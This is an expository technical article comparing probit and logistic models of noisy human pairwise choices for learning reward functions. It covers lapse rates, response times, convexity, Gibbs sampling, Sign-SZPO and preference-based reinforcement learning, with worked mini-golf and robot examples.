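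Horan also criticises noisy-choice models, specifically a later theory of Luce's that is equivalent to the logistic model for pairs, for leaving some chance of choosing the worse option however bad it is. The probit model does this too, although the chance soon becomes negligible as the gap between the rewards grows, and is about 1 in 90,000 at a gap of 6σ. Horan's own model combines Luce's two theories. Each option has a range of possible values, and the person always rejects an option whose range lies entirely below another's. The person then chooses at random among the remaining options, favouring those of higher value.

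### How people answer close comparisons

Laboratory evidence indicates that people choose more slowly and less predictably between options they rate similarly. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (Lee and Pezzulo, 2026) describes this as well established and adds that uncertainty about the options' values has the same effect. The pattern also helps to distinguish kinds of error, because noise in a person's estimate of each option makes answers more variable for close pairs in particular, while general lapses of attention do not (*Noise in Cognition*).

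The largest set of experiments comes from Shubatt and Yang, who updated their paper in October 2026. In one experiment, participants chose between phone plans for an imaginary customer with known data use, so one plan was always cheaper, and participants could earn more by finding it. In the other, they chose between payments at different dates. Each person made 50 choices, and some problems appeared twice. The two experiments covered 1,759 problems and more than 66,000 decisions. Shubatt and Yang also analysed existing data on over a million choices between lotteries.

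| Type of choice | Inconsistent answers, easiest comparisons | Inconsistent answers, hardest comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Phone plans | About 5% | More than four times as many |
| Payments at different dates | About 5% | About four times as many |
| Lotteries | 16% | Nearly 30% |

"Easiest" and "hardest" here refer to the ratio of value difference to feature difference. As the ratio fell, people made more mistakes, took longer to respond and doubted their choices more.

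Under the probit model, two independent answers to the same query differ with probability 2P(1 − P), which is 50% when the rewards are equal. An inconsistency rate of 5% corresponds to choosing the favoured option about 97% of the time, and a rate of 20% to about 89%. So even on the hardest phone-plan problems, people's choices were on average some way from 50/50, though people who remembered their first answer would look more consistent than they are.

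The ratio predicted difficulty just as well after Shubatt and Yang controlled for the difference in value. For phone plans they knew that difference exactly, so this is good evidence that similarity matters separately from closeness in value. A probit model with one fixed σ cannot reproduce the result. But the participants were comparing a few numbers on a screen, and the effect could be larger or smaller for people watching a robot move.

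People's choices, confidence and speed can disagree about which comparisons are hard. In *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) prove that the randomness of people's choices and their confidence in them are unrelated in general, and agree only under further conditions. The measures do agree in Shubatt and Yang's data, but this is an empirical finding, and a designer should not assume it will hold in a new task.

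The probit model does not predict response time. The usual explanation for slow answers is the drift-diffusion model, which *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) brings into reward learning. A person accumulates noisy evidence about which option is better and answers when the total reaches +a for one option or −a for the other. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate v, which grows with the reward difference. If the noise has unit variance, the average decision time is (a/v) tanh(av). It is longest, at a², when the rewards are equal and v is zero, and falls to about half that when v is 2/a.

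As predicted, people choose faster when the options differ more in value. In two studies of learning from immediate and delayed rewards, *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* reports that a one-unit increase in the value difference, on the scale of the regression, made choices about 5% and 4% faster. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* finds the same relationship in social decisions, both with and without time pressure. The relationship was weak and not statistically significant when participants had to wait ten seconds before answering, probably because many had already made up their minds.

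Speed is an imperfect measure of Δ, though, because people in the two studies of delayed rewards also chose faster when the combined value of the options was higher. The probit model does not include this total. A program that inferred a large Δ from every fast answer would overestimate Δ for two excellent trajectories.

If designers could correct for such influences, response times would provide information that choices don't. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, response times add the most information when a preference is strong and nearly all the choices are the same, which is when the Fisher information of an answer is lowest. In simulations with artificial response times, their method needed 61% to 83% as much data as a standard logistic model to reach the same accuracy.

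Kaufmann and colleagues tested response time as a signal of preference strength on real annotations, using a data set in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models, with four judgments per pair. They trained reward models to reproduce the strength of each preference as well as its direction. Response time was a poor signal, perhaps because the workers also had to fill in ratings and justifications, which may have hidden any difference in decision time. Agreement among the four workers was a much better signal, and using it improved the score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over the logistic model. This fits the idea that people disagree more about close pairs, but some of the disagreement may reflect different tastes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) separates differences in taste from inconsistency by asking the same annotator twice.

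Two clips with nearly equal scores under a task's official reward function may be far apart under the reward function a person actually uses. In an experiment from *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated behaviour while seeing each clip's official score. For some pairs, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower score because the other one looked clumsy or indirect.

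A draw between two answers may not mean that their rewards are close. Tang and colleagues studied three data sets, with about 160,000 comparisons in total, in which users chose between answers from two language models or declared a draw. Users declared a draw in 30% to 40% of the comparisons. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference to how often this happened, though draws were slightly rarer in the largest tenth of gaps. If draws came from small differences, they should have been most common between models with similar ratings. Draws were about 37% more likely on very easy questions than on other questions, and 35% more likely on highly objective ones.

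Tang and colleagues conclude that a draw does not show that two models are equally good, and ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions by 1% to 3%. This is weaker evidence against the idea that people declare a draw when the rewards of two particular answers differ by less than some threshold. A strong model and a weak one can both answer an easy question perfectly, so their answers can have nearly the same reward even though the models' average ratings are far apart.

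## Probit and logistic models compared

The probit formula depends on the assumption that errors in perceived reward are normal. If the errors follow a double-exponential distribution instead, the same argument leads to the logistic model. Both models pass the scaled reward difference through an S-shaped curve called a link function, which is Φ(x) for the probit model and 1/(1 + e^(−x)) for the logistic model.

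### Deriving the logistic model

As before, the person perceives R(A) + e(A) and R(B) + e(B) and chooses the larger. Each error is now below x with probability exp(−e^(−x/β)), where β sets the amount of noise. The standard deviation of each error is about 1.28β, and large overestimates are more common than large underestimates.

Yellott gives a short derivation. A double-exponential error equals −β log Y, where Y is the waiting time for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment and takes one unit of time on average. The person therefore chooses A when

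R(A) − β log Y(A) > R(B) − β log Y(B).

Dividing by β and taking exponentials turns this into

Y(A)/v(A) < Y(B)/v(B), where v(A) = e^(R(A)/β) and v(B) = e^(R(B)/β).

Dividing a waiting time by v makes the event v times as frequent. The choice is now a race between two alarms that ring at rates v(A) and v(B), and the person chooses A if A's alarm rings first. The probability density for A's alarm ringing at time t while B's is still silent is v(A)e^(−v(A)t) × e^(−v(B)t). Integrating over all t gives

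P(A chosen) = v(A)/(v(A) + v(B)) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/β)).

With β = 1, a player whose rewards for the blue and green shots are 7 and 6 chooses blue 73% of the time. In the middle form of the equation, v is a positive strength, so a trajectory three times as strong as the other is chosen three times in four. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this form to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

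Stern (1990), in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, connects the logistic model to the probit by extending the race to a contest in which the first player to score r points wins. When r is 1, this is the race between alarms, which gives the logistic model. As r grows, the model approaches the probit, because the time needed to score r points is the sum of r independent waiting times, which is close to normal when r is large.

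### How close the two curves are

The two models' noise scales are in different units, so comparing the models fairly requires rescaling one of the curves. Replacing Φ(z) with a logistic function of 1.7z changes the probability by less than 0.01 at every z. Using 1.81 instead of 1.7 would match the standard deviations but leave a larger maximum gap between the curves.

| z | Reward difference Δ | Chance of choosing the worse trajectory, probit | Same chance, logistic |
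|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71σ | 0.309 | 0.299 |
| 1 | 1.41σ | 0.159 | 0.154 |
| 2 | 2.83σ | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 4.24σ | 0.0013 | 0.0061 |
| 4 | 5.66σ | 0.00003 | 0.0011 |

For most pairs that a person finds even slightly difficult, the choice of model hardly matters. On very easy pairs, the predicted error rates differ little in absolute terms but by a large factor. At z = 4, the probit model predicts one mistake in about 32,000 answers, while the logistic model predicts one in about 900. This is because the normal curve's tail shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2), while the logistic curve's shrinks only like e^(−1.7z).

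### One wrong answer to an easy question

These tails affect fitting because the penalty for each answer, called the loss, is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward function gave that answer. The gradient, the rate at which the loss falls as z rises, measures how strongly one answer affects the fitted rewards. In the next table, z is negative because the person chose the trajectory with the lower fitted reward.

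| z for the chosen trajectory | Probit loss | Logistic loss | Probit gradient | Logistic gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| −2 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| −3 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| −4 | 10.4 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 1.7 |

The logistic gradient never exceeds 1.7, however surprising the answer. The probit gradient keeps growing, roughly in proportion to the size of z.

Suppose a mini-golf player cares only about speed, so that z is a weight w times the difference in speed between two shots. The player answers 50 queries in which the speeds differ by one unit and picks the faster shot 42 times. The probit fit gives w = 0.99 and the rescaled logistic fit gives 0.98. If the player then presses the wrong button on one additional query in which the speeds differ by four units, the probit weight falls by over 40%, to 0.57, and the logistic weight falls by about 30%, to 0.68.

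The models also differ in the relative probabilities they give to sets of mistakes. Suppose shot A is better than B by one unit of z, and B is better than C by the same amount. A player who chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A makes one large mistake, while the three opposite choices include two smaller mistakes. The logistic model gives both patterns a probability of 2.3%. The probit model gives the pattern with the large mistake a probability of 1.6% and the other 2.5%.

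In the logistic model, this equality holds whatever the rewards are. Hamilton and colleagues explain that, if we know which pairs the person compared, we can therefore learn as much about the items' strengths from how many times each item won as from the full set of answers. In the probit model, it also matters which items each one beat.

If the noise is normal, the probit model's strong response is justified, because noise alone would so rarely cause a mistake at z = 4 that the answer is good evidence against the fitted rewards. But people also misread the screen, get distracted or press the wrong key, and these accidents can happen on easy pairs as well as hard ones.

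### Allowing for lapses

A lapse rate ε handles such accidents directly. The person answers at random in a fraction ε of queries and follows the probit model in the rest:

P(A chosen) = (1 − ε)Φ(z) + ε/2.

Half of the random answers are right by luck, so the error rate on very easy pairs is about ε/2. A designer could therefore estimate ε by including some queries with obvious answers. If a person gets 1% of them wrong, ε is about 2%.

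With ε = 0.1, the surprising answer at z = −4 has a loss of 3.0 instead of 10.4, and its gradient falls from 4.2 to about 0.002. The gradient is largest, at about 1.1, for mildly surprising answers near z = −1.1, and shrinks as answers become more surprising. The logistic gradient levels off at 1.7, so even a very implausible answer still affects the fit.

Christiano and colleagues used the same idea with a logistic model in their 2017 experiments. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every choice probability between 5% and 95%. They reasoned that people have a constant chance of making an error, however large the reward difference.

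Including a lapse rate ε almost completely prevents the wrong answer from changing the mini-golf fit. The weight is 1.02 both before and after that answer with ε = 0.02, and 1.16 both before and after with ε = 0.1. With the larger ε, more of the eight mistakes on ordinary pairs count as accidents, so the player appears more sensitive to speed. If the player never answered at random on those pairs, 1.16 is about 17% too high.

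Fading gradients also have a drawback, because when an answer and a reward function disagree sharply, the reward function may be wrong, especially early in fitting. A program that starts from badly wrong rewards and uses a large ε gets almost no correction from the answers that contradict those rewards most.

### What choices reveal about the noise

Cramér's theorem lets choices between pairs identify independent normal errors, but no such result holds for the logistic model. Yellott cites a 1964 example by R. G. Laha of a distribution other than the double-exponential whose differences are also exactly logistic. Its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott doubted that anyone would base a theory of choice on it. But because such a distribution exists, no experiment with pairs alone, however large, can show that the noise is double-exponential.

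Logistic choices can arise without noisy rewards. In *Response Strengths and Choice Probability* (1960), the psychologist Gordon Bower modelled a rat at the fork of a T-shaped maze. The rat looks left or right at random, then either enters the alley it is looking at, with some fixed probability for that alley, or turns back and looks again. If the probabilities are p(A) and p(B), the rat ends up in alley A with probability p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)), which is the logistic formula with p in place of v. The model also predicted how often the rats looked back and forth before choosing, so Bower had some evidence for the process as well as for the final choices.

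With more than two options, the logistic model becomes the softmax, in which the probability of choosing an option is its strength v divided by the total strength of the available options. Yellott proves that if a model with independent errors matches the logistic model's predictions for every triple as well as every pair, its noise must be double-exponential.

He explains what is special about the double-exponential distribution with a choice of drinks. A person can have coffee, tea or milk, and the host replaces each cup with k identical cups. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. In a noisy-reward model, each cup has its own error, and the person picks the cup with the highest perceived reward. The highest of k double-exponential errors has the same distribution as a single error, shifted upwards by β log k. All three drinks get the same shift, so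 the choice probabilities don't change. No other noise distribution has this property for every k. With normal noise, the highest of many errors varies less than a single error does, so extra cups make the person more likely to choose their favourite drink.

The size of the effect depends on the number of options. In the next table, one option is better than the others, which are all equally good. The noise is set so that in both models the best option has a 76% chance of being chosen over any single alternative.

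| Options on offer | Best option chosen, probit | Best option chosen, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 76% |
| 3 | 63% | 61% |
| 10 | 34% | 26% |

With three options, the probit and logistic models can be told apart in principle, but their predictions differ by only two percentage points. The difference is clear with ten options, and fewer than 200 answers would usually be enough to detect it, provided that the amount of noise in the person's answers doesn't change as options are added.

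*Revisiting the connection between the Luce's choice rule and signal detection theory* compares the softmax and Gaussian models in memory experiments that varied the number of alternatives while using the same stimuli. Each model could closely reproduce the other's predictions, but the softmax parameter changed with the number of alternatives, while the Gaussian parameter, d′, stayed stable. This favours normal noise for recognition memory. It is an open question whether this also holds for judging trajectories, since a person can take in a list of words much faster than ten videos of a robot.

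### How much data it takes to tell the models apart

An experimenter who has only pairwise comparisons can test the two models by using two comparisons to predict a third. If a player chooses blue over green 76% of the time and green over red 76% of the time, the probit model predicts that the player will choose blue over red 92.1% of the time. In the logistic model, the odds multiply. The odds for each of the first two pairs are 0.76/0.24, or about 3.17, so the odds of choosing blue over red are about 10 to 1, which is 90.9%. Even if the experimenter knew the first two percentages exactly, they would need roughly 2,200 answers on the third pair for the difference between the predictions to reach two standard errors.

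Similarly, Bower compared the two theories and wrote that their predictions generally differ by less than one percentage point, so choosing between them would take thousands of observations on every pair. He then reported results from a study by P. T. Young that agree well with the logistic rule. Rats chose sugar over wheat 55% of the time and wheat over casein, a milk protein, 70% of the time. From these rates, the logistic rule predicts that they would choose sugar over casein 74.0% of the time, and the probit rule predicts 74.2%. They did so 73.8% of the time, so the result supports both models equally.

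Even a model with a visibly different curve can be hard to rule out. In 1969 Richard Dawkins proposed a threshold model of animal choice, which for pairs is the same as assuming that the difference between the errors follows a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve with heavy tails. In the mini-golf example, the threshold model would predict 88.5%. Yellott reports that the threshold model, the logistic and the probit all fitted Dawkins's large collection of paired choices very well.

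Statisticians face the same problem whenever they model yes-or-no outcomes. Giles (2016), in *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models*, summarises a study by Chen and Tsurumi that tested five criteria for picking the right model from data. None worked well when the two outcomes were about equally common. When one outcome was much more common, only two worked, and they needed at least 1,000 observations. Giles adds that Chambers and Cox's 1967 hypothesis test also needs fairly large samples. Hamilton and colleagues cite the same 1967 paper and a 1992 study by Stern for their conclusion that the fitted models are usually very similar.

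The number of answers needed also depends on which pairs the experimenter uses. Suppose the noise is normal and the experimenter knows z. At z = 0.5, the experimenter would need about 15,000 answers, on average, for the data to favour the probit over the rescaled logistic by 20 to 1. At z = 2 the number would be about 1,800, and at z = 3 about 1,100.

Easy pairs therefore best distinguish the two models, but people also lapse on them. At z = 3 the probit model predicts mistakes in 0.13% of answers and the logistic model in 0.6%. A lapse rate of only 2% adds about 1 percentage point to both. An experimenter who ignored lapses could conclude that the noise has logistic tails when it is actually normal and the person occasionally presses the wrong button.

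### Practical reasons for each choice

Designers mostly choose between the two models for convenience, since they can rarely tell from data which is more accurate. The logistic model has the simpler gradient: its derivative with respect to the scaled reward difference is the predicted probability of the observed answer minus one. The probit gradient requires the ratio φ(z)/Φ(z), which a carelessly written program can fail to compute when the observed answer is very surprising. In 32-bit arithmetic, Φ(z) rounds to zero once z is below about −14, and its logarithm is then infinite. Standard numerical libraries avoid this by computing log Φ directly.

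The logistic model also extends easily to several options, because the softmax is a simple fraction. The probit model generally has no such formula for three or more options, so a program has to evaluate an integral numerically. Giles cites this computational advantage as a reason to prefer the logistic model with several outcomes, but warns about a side effect called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding a third option never changes the ratio between the probabilities of the first two.

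The logistic model's softmax can give odd results when options are similar. Suppose a player likes shots A and B equally and chooses each half the time. The robot then adds a third shot that is almost identical to A. The softmax gives each shot a probability of one third, so B's probability falls from one half to one third. A probit model can give the two similar shots highly correlated errors, so that they mostly split A's original share and B keeps almost half. A probit model with independent errors lacks this advantage, so the designer has to specify or estimate the correlations.

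The main advantage of the probit is that normal noise in the answers is easy to combine with normal uncertainty about the rewards, so probit models are common with Gaussian processes.

In reward models for language, both links can describe disagreement between people instead of inconsistency within one person. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, suppose that each annotator always gives the same answer but has a personal bias towards each response. The randomness comes from which annotator sees the query. The model is logistic if the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, and probit if they follow a normal distribution. Sun and colleagues say that rating systems for games use the logistic curve because it fits results better and is mathematically convenient.

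They also argue that the exact link function often doesn't matter. If a program only uses the reward model to pick the best of several responses, any reward function that ranks them correctly is enough. They propose training an ordinary binary classifier as an alternative.

When outcomes are uncertain, a reward function can rank them all correctly and still lead the robot to make the wrong choice. Suppose one way of hitting the ball always earns 7 points, while another earns 5 or 10 with equal probability. The second is better on average, at 7.5 points. If a fitted reward function assigned 8 points to the 10-point outcome, it would still rank every outcome correctly, but the second way would average 6.5 and the robot would choose the first.

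### Learning without knowing the link

A designer who trusts neither curve can use a method that assumes much less. For reinforcement learning, *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) assumes that the link is smooth, strictly increasing and symmetric, with a probability of one half at zero and a positive slope there. The probit and logistic links both meet these conditions.

Their algorithm improves a policy, the rule a robot uses to choose its actions, without fitting a reward function. Each update has four steps:

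1. Add a small random change to the policy's parameters.
2. Run the old and new policies to produce N pairs of batches, with D trajectories in each batch.
3. Ask which batch in each pair is better on average.
4. Move the parameters in the direction of the random change if the new policy wins most of the comparisons, and in the opposite direction if it loses.

The method works because every link function of this kind gives the better batch a probability above one half. The majority vote therefore shows which policy is better, but not by how much. For a small change to the policy, the improvement usually has the same sign as the inner product of the change and the gradient of expected reward. Moving in the direction of changes that help, and in the opposite direction of changes that hurt, therefore follows the gradient on average.

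Zhang and Ying prove that the average size of the gradient shrinks towards zero at a rate of, ignoring constants and logarithms,

√d × (√(H/T) + 1/(√s N^(1/4)) + √ε_D).

Here d is the number of policy parameters, H the length of a trajectory, T the number of updates and s the slope of the link at zero. A small gradient means that no small change would improve the policy much, but the policy may not be the best one. The middle term comes from noisy answers, and halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons per update. For the probit model s is about 0.28/σ, so noisier people slow learning.

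The last term, ε_D, is the smallest gap in expected reward at which the comparisons reliably favour the better policy. It shrinks at least as fast as H/√D, up to logarithms, because larger batches represent their policies more accurately. But Zhang and Ying concede that people may not be able to judge the average quality of a large batch. The size of the random change also involves a trade-off. If it is too small, the policies are nearly equal and the answers are nearly random, but if it is too large, the sign no longer follows the local gradient. The ideal size depends on the link, so in practice the designer has to tune it.

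Zhang and Ying tested Sign-SZPO on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with a program generating the answers from the true rewards. The program used either a logistic link or a linear link, where the probability rises in a straight line until it reaches 1. They compared Sign-SZPO with four other methods. Three assume a logistic link: ZPG, which estimates how much better or worse the new policy is; online DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons; and a reward model combined with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The fourth, an evolution strategy, keeps whichever policy wins and assumes no link. Each update used only one pair of trajectories. The table gives the average total reward of the final policy.

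| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model with PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO when its assumed link was correct. Under the linear link, ZPG's score fell by 22% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by 3% and 2%. Zhang and Ying attribute ZPG's losses to the wrong link, which they say makes the size of each update wrong but not its direction.

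This explanation does not cover the evolution strategy, which assumes no link but still scored 22% lower on Hopper when the answers came from the linear link. Changing the link may also have changed how noisy the answers were, which could explain some of ZPG's loss as well. The experiment did not include a probit link. A straight line that reaches certainty at a finite reward difference departs from the logistic curve much more than Φ does, so a designer who used a logistic model for people with normal noise should expect a smaller loss than in this experiment.

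Sign-SZPO keeps its assumptions weak by treating a narrow win the same as an overwhelming one, which discards information. It also never fits a reward function, so it needs new answers for every update, and a designer has no learned reward to inspect or use to train a different robot.

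## Fitting linear and neural reward functions

Sign-SZPO does not use a reward function, but most programs fit one by searching for the rewards that make the person's answers most probable. With the probit model, they do this by minimising a single function.

### The probit loss

For each answer, let z be the fitted reward of the chosen trajectory minus that of the rejected one, divided by √2σ. Then z is positive when the reward function agrees with the answer and negative when it disagrees. The likelihood is the product of Φ(z) over all the answers. Because a product of hundreds of probabilities is inconveniently small, programs take its logarithm and reverse the sign. The result is the negative log-likelihood:

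L = sum over all answers of −ln Φ(z).

The slope of Φ is φ, so the slope of −ln Φ(z) is −φ(z)/Φ(z). Write h(z) for the ratio φ(z)/Φ(z). Since the slope of φ(z) is −zφ(z), the quotient rule gives the second derivative. For one answer:

- First derivative with respect to z: −h(z)
- Second derivative with respect to z: h(z)(z + h(z))

Raising the chosen trajectory's reward by one unit increases z by 1/(√2σ), and raising the rejected trajectory's reward decreases z by the same amount. In gradient descent, each answer therefore pushes the chosen reward up and the rejected reward down by equal amounts, proportional to h(z)/(√2σ). The push is weak if the answer was likely under the current reward function and strong if it was unlikely.

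For example, suppose σ = 1, the step size is 1, and two shots both start at a reward of 0. A first answer of "A" moves the rewards to 0.56 and −0.56. After that, a second "A" would move each reward only another 0.26, but a "B" would move each back by 0.97.

If the person answers the same query many times and chooses A a proportion p of the time, the gradients from the A and B answers cancel when Φ(Δ/(√2σ)) = p. Solving for the reward difference Δ gives Thurstone's relation, Δ = √2σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

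### Three trajectories, three hundred answers

Suppose that σ = 1 and a person compares each pair of three trajectories 100 times. A beats B 76 times, B beats C 76 times, and A beats C 92 times. Since Φ⁻¹(0.76) is 0.706, the first two reward differences are both √2 × 0.706 ≈ 1.00. Φ⁻¹(0.92) is 1.405, so the third is √2 × 1.405 ≈ 1.99. Setting R(C) to 0 gives R(B) ≈ 1 and R(A) ≈ 2. The first two differences add up to 2.00 rather than 1.99, which is well within sampling error.

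Now suppose that A beats C only 80 times. That pair alone implies that A is 1.19 above C, while the other two pairs together still imply 2.00. The answers therefore fail Yellott's test, and no three rewards can satisfy all three equations, whatever σ is. Minimising L gives compromise rewards of 1.49, 0.74 and 0.

| Pair | Times the first one won | Δ from this pair alone | Fitted Δ | Wins predicted by the fit |
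|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 76 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 70 |
| B and C | 76 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 70 |
| A and C | 80 | 1.19 | 1.49 | 85 |

If the probit model were correct, a misfit at least this large would occur by chance in only about 2% of experiments. A designer would have some reason to doubt the model, but the fitting program would return the three rewards without a warning.

### Linear rewards and probit regression

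Giving every trajectory its own reward does not work if the robot keeps showing new ones. A common solution is to make R a weighted sum of features, such as the speed and angle of a shot. The reward difference between A and B is then the same weighted sum of the differences between their features.

Statisticians call this probit regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The feature differences are the inputs and the person's answer is the outcome. Koyejo's lecture slides *Human Preference Models* recommend it for linear rewards with Gaussian noise, and write the probability as Φ of the weighted difference, without √2σ. Most statistical software also omits √2σ, so the designer must multiply its coefficients by √2σ to recover the weights in R. The designer should also switch off the intercept, a constant the software adds to the weighted sum by default. With an intercept,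 the model assumes that the person favours whichever trajectory came first, even between two identical ones. Some people do have this bias, and the intercept is then a simple way to model it.

The loss L is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the weights. For a single answer, the second derivative of the loss in any direction is h(z)(z + h(z)) times a squared number, so L is convex if z + h(z) is always positive. This clearly holds when z is zero or above. When z is negative, h(z) equals the average of all standard normal draws that land above −z, which must itself be above −z. Any weights at which the gradient is zero therefore give the best possible fit, wherever the optimization started. Adding a lapse rate removes this guarantee, because the loss then flattens out for very surprising answers.

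### When the answers never conflict

A convex loss can lack a minimum. Suppose a mini-golf player chooses the faster shot in all 50 queries, the speeds always differ by one unit, and z is a weight w times the difference in speed. The total loss is 8.6 at w = 1, 1.2 at w = 2 and 0.07 at w = 3. It keeps falling towards zero as w grows but never reaches it, so no finite weight is best.

The same thing happens whenever some reward function agrees with every answer. Multiplying that function by 2 doubles every z, which lowers every −ln Φ(z). *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) proves a corresponding theorem for logistic losses with graded answers. In small data sets with many features, some reward function often agrees with every answer. If there are at least as many features as queries and the feature differences are linearly independent, then for any set of answers, even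 random ones, some weights agree with all of them.

A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s solves the problem because it adds w²/(2s²) to the loss, and this term eventually grows faster than the rest of the loss falls. In the example, the best weight is 2.12 if s = 1 and 3.56 if s = 10. The player likes speed in both fits, but the first predicts a mistake in 1.7% of such queries and the second in 0.02%. Fifty unanimous answers aren't enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth, so the fitted strength of the preference comes largely from the prior.

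The choice of prior also affects whether the posterior is a probability distribution. With a proper normal prior it always is, but with a flat prior it depends on the data, as *Convergence complexity analysis of Albert and Chib's algorithm for Bayesian probit regression* (2017) explains. When the player's answers all agree, the likelihood stays close to 1 for every large w, so the likelihood times a flat prior has an infinite integral and cannot be normalized.

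### Sampling the posterior with latent rewards

The posterior shows how uncertain the weights are, which a single best set of weights does not. But the product of a normal prior and many Φ terms has no simple form to sample from. Albert and Chib (1993), in *Bayesian analysis of binary and polychotomous response data*, avoided this problem by treating the noisy perceived rewards as missing data.

If the program knew the perceived reward difference behind each answer, the problem would be ordinary linear regression, where a normal prior leads to a normal posterior. The program doesn't know these differences, but it can guess them. In units where √2σ = 1, it starts from any weights and alternates between two steps:

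1. For each query, draw a perceived difference from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on the difference that the current weights predict. Keep only positive values if the person answered "A" and only negative values if they answered "B".
2. Treat these draws as measurements, work out the normal posterior for the weights by linear regression, and draw new weights from it.

After enough rounds, the weights behave like draws from the exact posterior. Statisticians call this kind of alternation Gibbs sampling.

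The player from the comparison of the two link functions chose the faster shot in 42 of 50 queries. If the current weight w is 1, the perceived advantage of the faster shot averages 1.29 in those 42 queries and −0.53 in the other 8. The regression adds up the 50 advantages and divides by 51, which is the number of queries plus 1 for a prior on w with a standard deviation of 1. The new weight is therefore drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of about 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Over many rounds, the standard deviation of the weights is larger, at about 0.21.

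Successive draws resemble each other, so a program may need many rounds. *Mixing times of data-augmentation Gibbs samplers for high-dimensional probit regression* (Ascolani and Zanella, 2025) proves an upper limit on the number of rounds that is proportional to 2 + λ, where λ is large if the prior is weak or many queries test the same combination of features. In the mini-golf example λ is 50s², so 2 + λ is 52 for s = 1 and 5,002 for s = 10.

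The limit covers the worst possible answers, and the sampler needs far fewer rounds for the 42-to-8 split. With s = 1, the correlation between successive draws is about 0.55, so the starting point has almost no effect after about ten rounds. If the answers are unanimous and s = 10, the posterior for w has a standard deviation of about 6, but each round moves w by only about 0.2, so crossing the distribution takes hundreds of rounds.

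An intercept can also slow the sampler. If the intercept's prior keeps the same width as the data set grows, Ascolani and Zanella's limit increases in proportion to the number of answers.

### From whole trajectories to single steps

To plan, a robot often needs a reward for each step, but the person judges only whole trajectories. Working out which steps led to the person's answer is called credit assignment. With a finite number of states and actions, probit regression can do this if the features are visit counts, the number of times a trajectory takes each action in each state. If R is the sum of the rewards for the steps, the weight on each count is the reward for taking that action in that state.

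Suppose a robot crosses a room in four steps. Trajectory A has three slow steps on carpet and one fast step on tile. Trajectory B has one slow step on carpet, two fast steps on carpet and one fast step on tile. Subtracting B's counts from A's gives +2 for slow steps on carpet and −2 for fast steps on carpet. If the person answers "A", the program raises the reward for slow steps on carpet and lowers the reward for fast ones by the same amount. The reward for the tile step stays the same because each trajectory has one.

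We cannot tell from one answer whether the person likes slow steps on carpet or dislikes fast ones. Queries that compare each kind of step with something else can distinguish these possibilities, up to a constant that comparisons cannot determine.

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm around visit counts. The robot starts without knowing the rewards or how its actions change the state, and keeps a posterior for each. It then repeats three steps:

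1. Draw one set of rewards and one model of the environment from the posteriors, and compute the best policy for that combination. Do this twice to get two policies.
2. Run both policies and ask the person which trajectory is better.
3. Update the posterior over rewards with the answer, and the posterior over the environment with the observed movements.

When the posteriors are wide, the two policies tend to differ, so the robot explores. As the posteriors narrow, both approach the best policy.

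For the reward update, Novoseller and colleagues compared three methods. The simplest is linear regression, which treats the answers as the numbers +½ and −½ and gives a closed-form posterior. The second is Gaussian process regression. The third fits a response model with a link function by minimising the negative log-likelihood plus a term for the prior. They note that this minimisation problem is convex for both Φ and the logistic function, but they used the logistic in their experiments.

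They also proved a limit on regret, the total reward lost by not following the best policy from the start. With m states, k actions and T steps, regret eventually grows no faster than m√(2kT log k), with high probability. Because this limit grows with the square root of T, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The proof covers only the linear regression method and assumes a linear link.

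In three simulated tasks with 12 to 300 step rewards to learn, a program generated the answers from the true rewards using logistic or linear noise. The algorithm clearly outperformed an earlier preference-based method and was competitive with one that received the true reward at every step. Its performance depended little on which of the three update methods it used. This suggests that the exact link function matters less than the visit counts if the goal is good behaviour, although none of the answers came from people.

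### What changes with a neural network

Visit counts are impractical for a robot arm, whose position and speed vary continuously. Christiano and colleagues instead had a neural network predict a reward for each step and added up the predictions over a clip. For text, as Lambert describes, developers usually start from a language model and add a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into a single score. The loss can still be the sum of −ln Φ(z), and training on each answer still raises the preferred option's reward relative to the other's. To do this, the program must calculate how each of the network's weights affects the two rewards.

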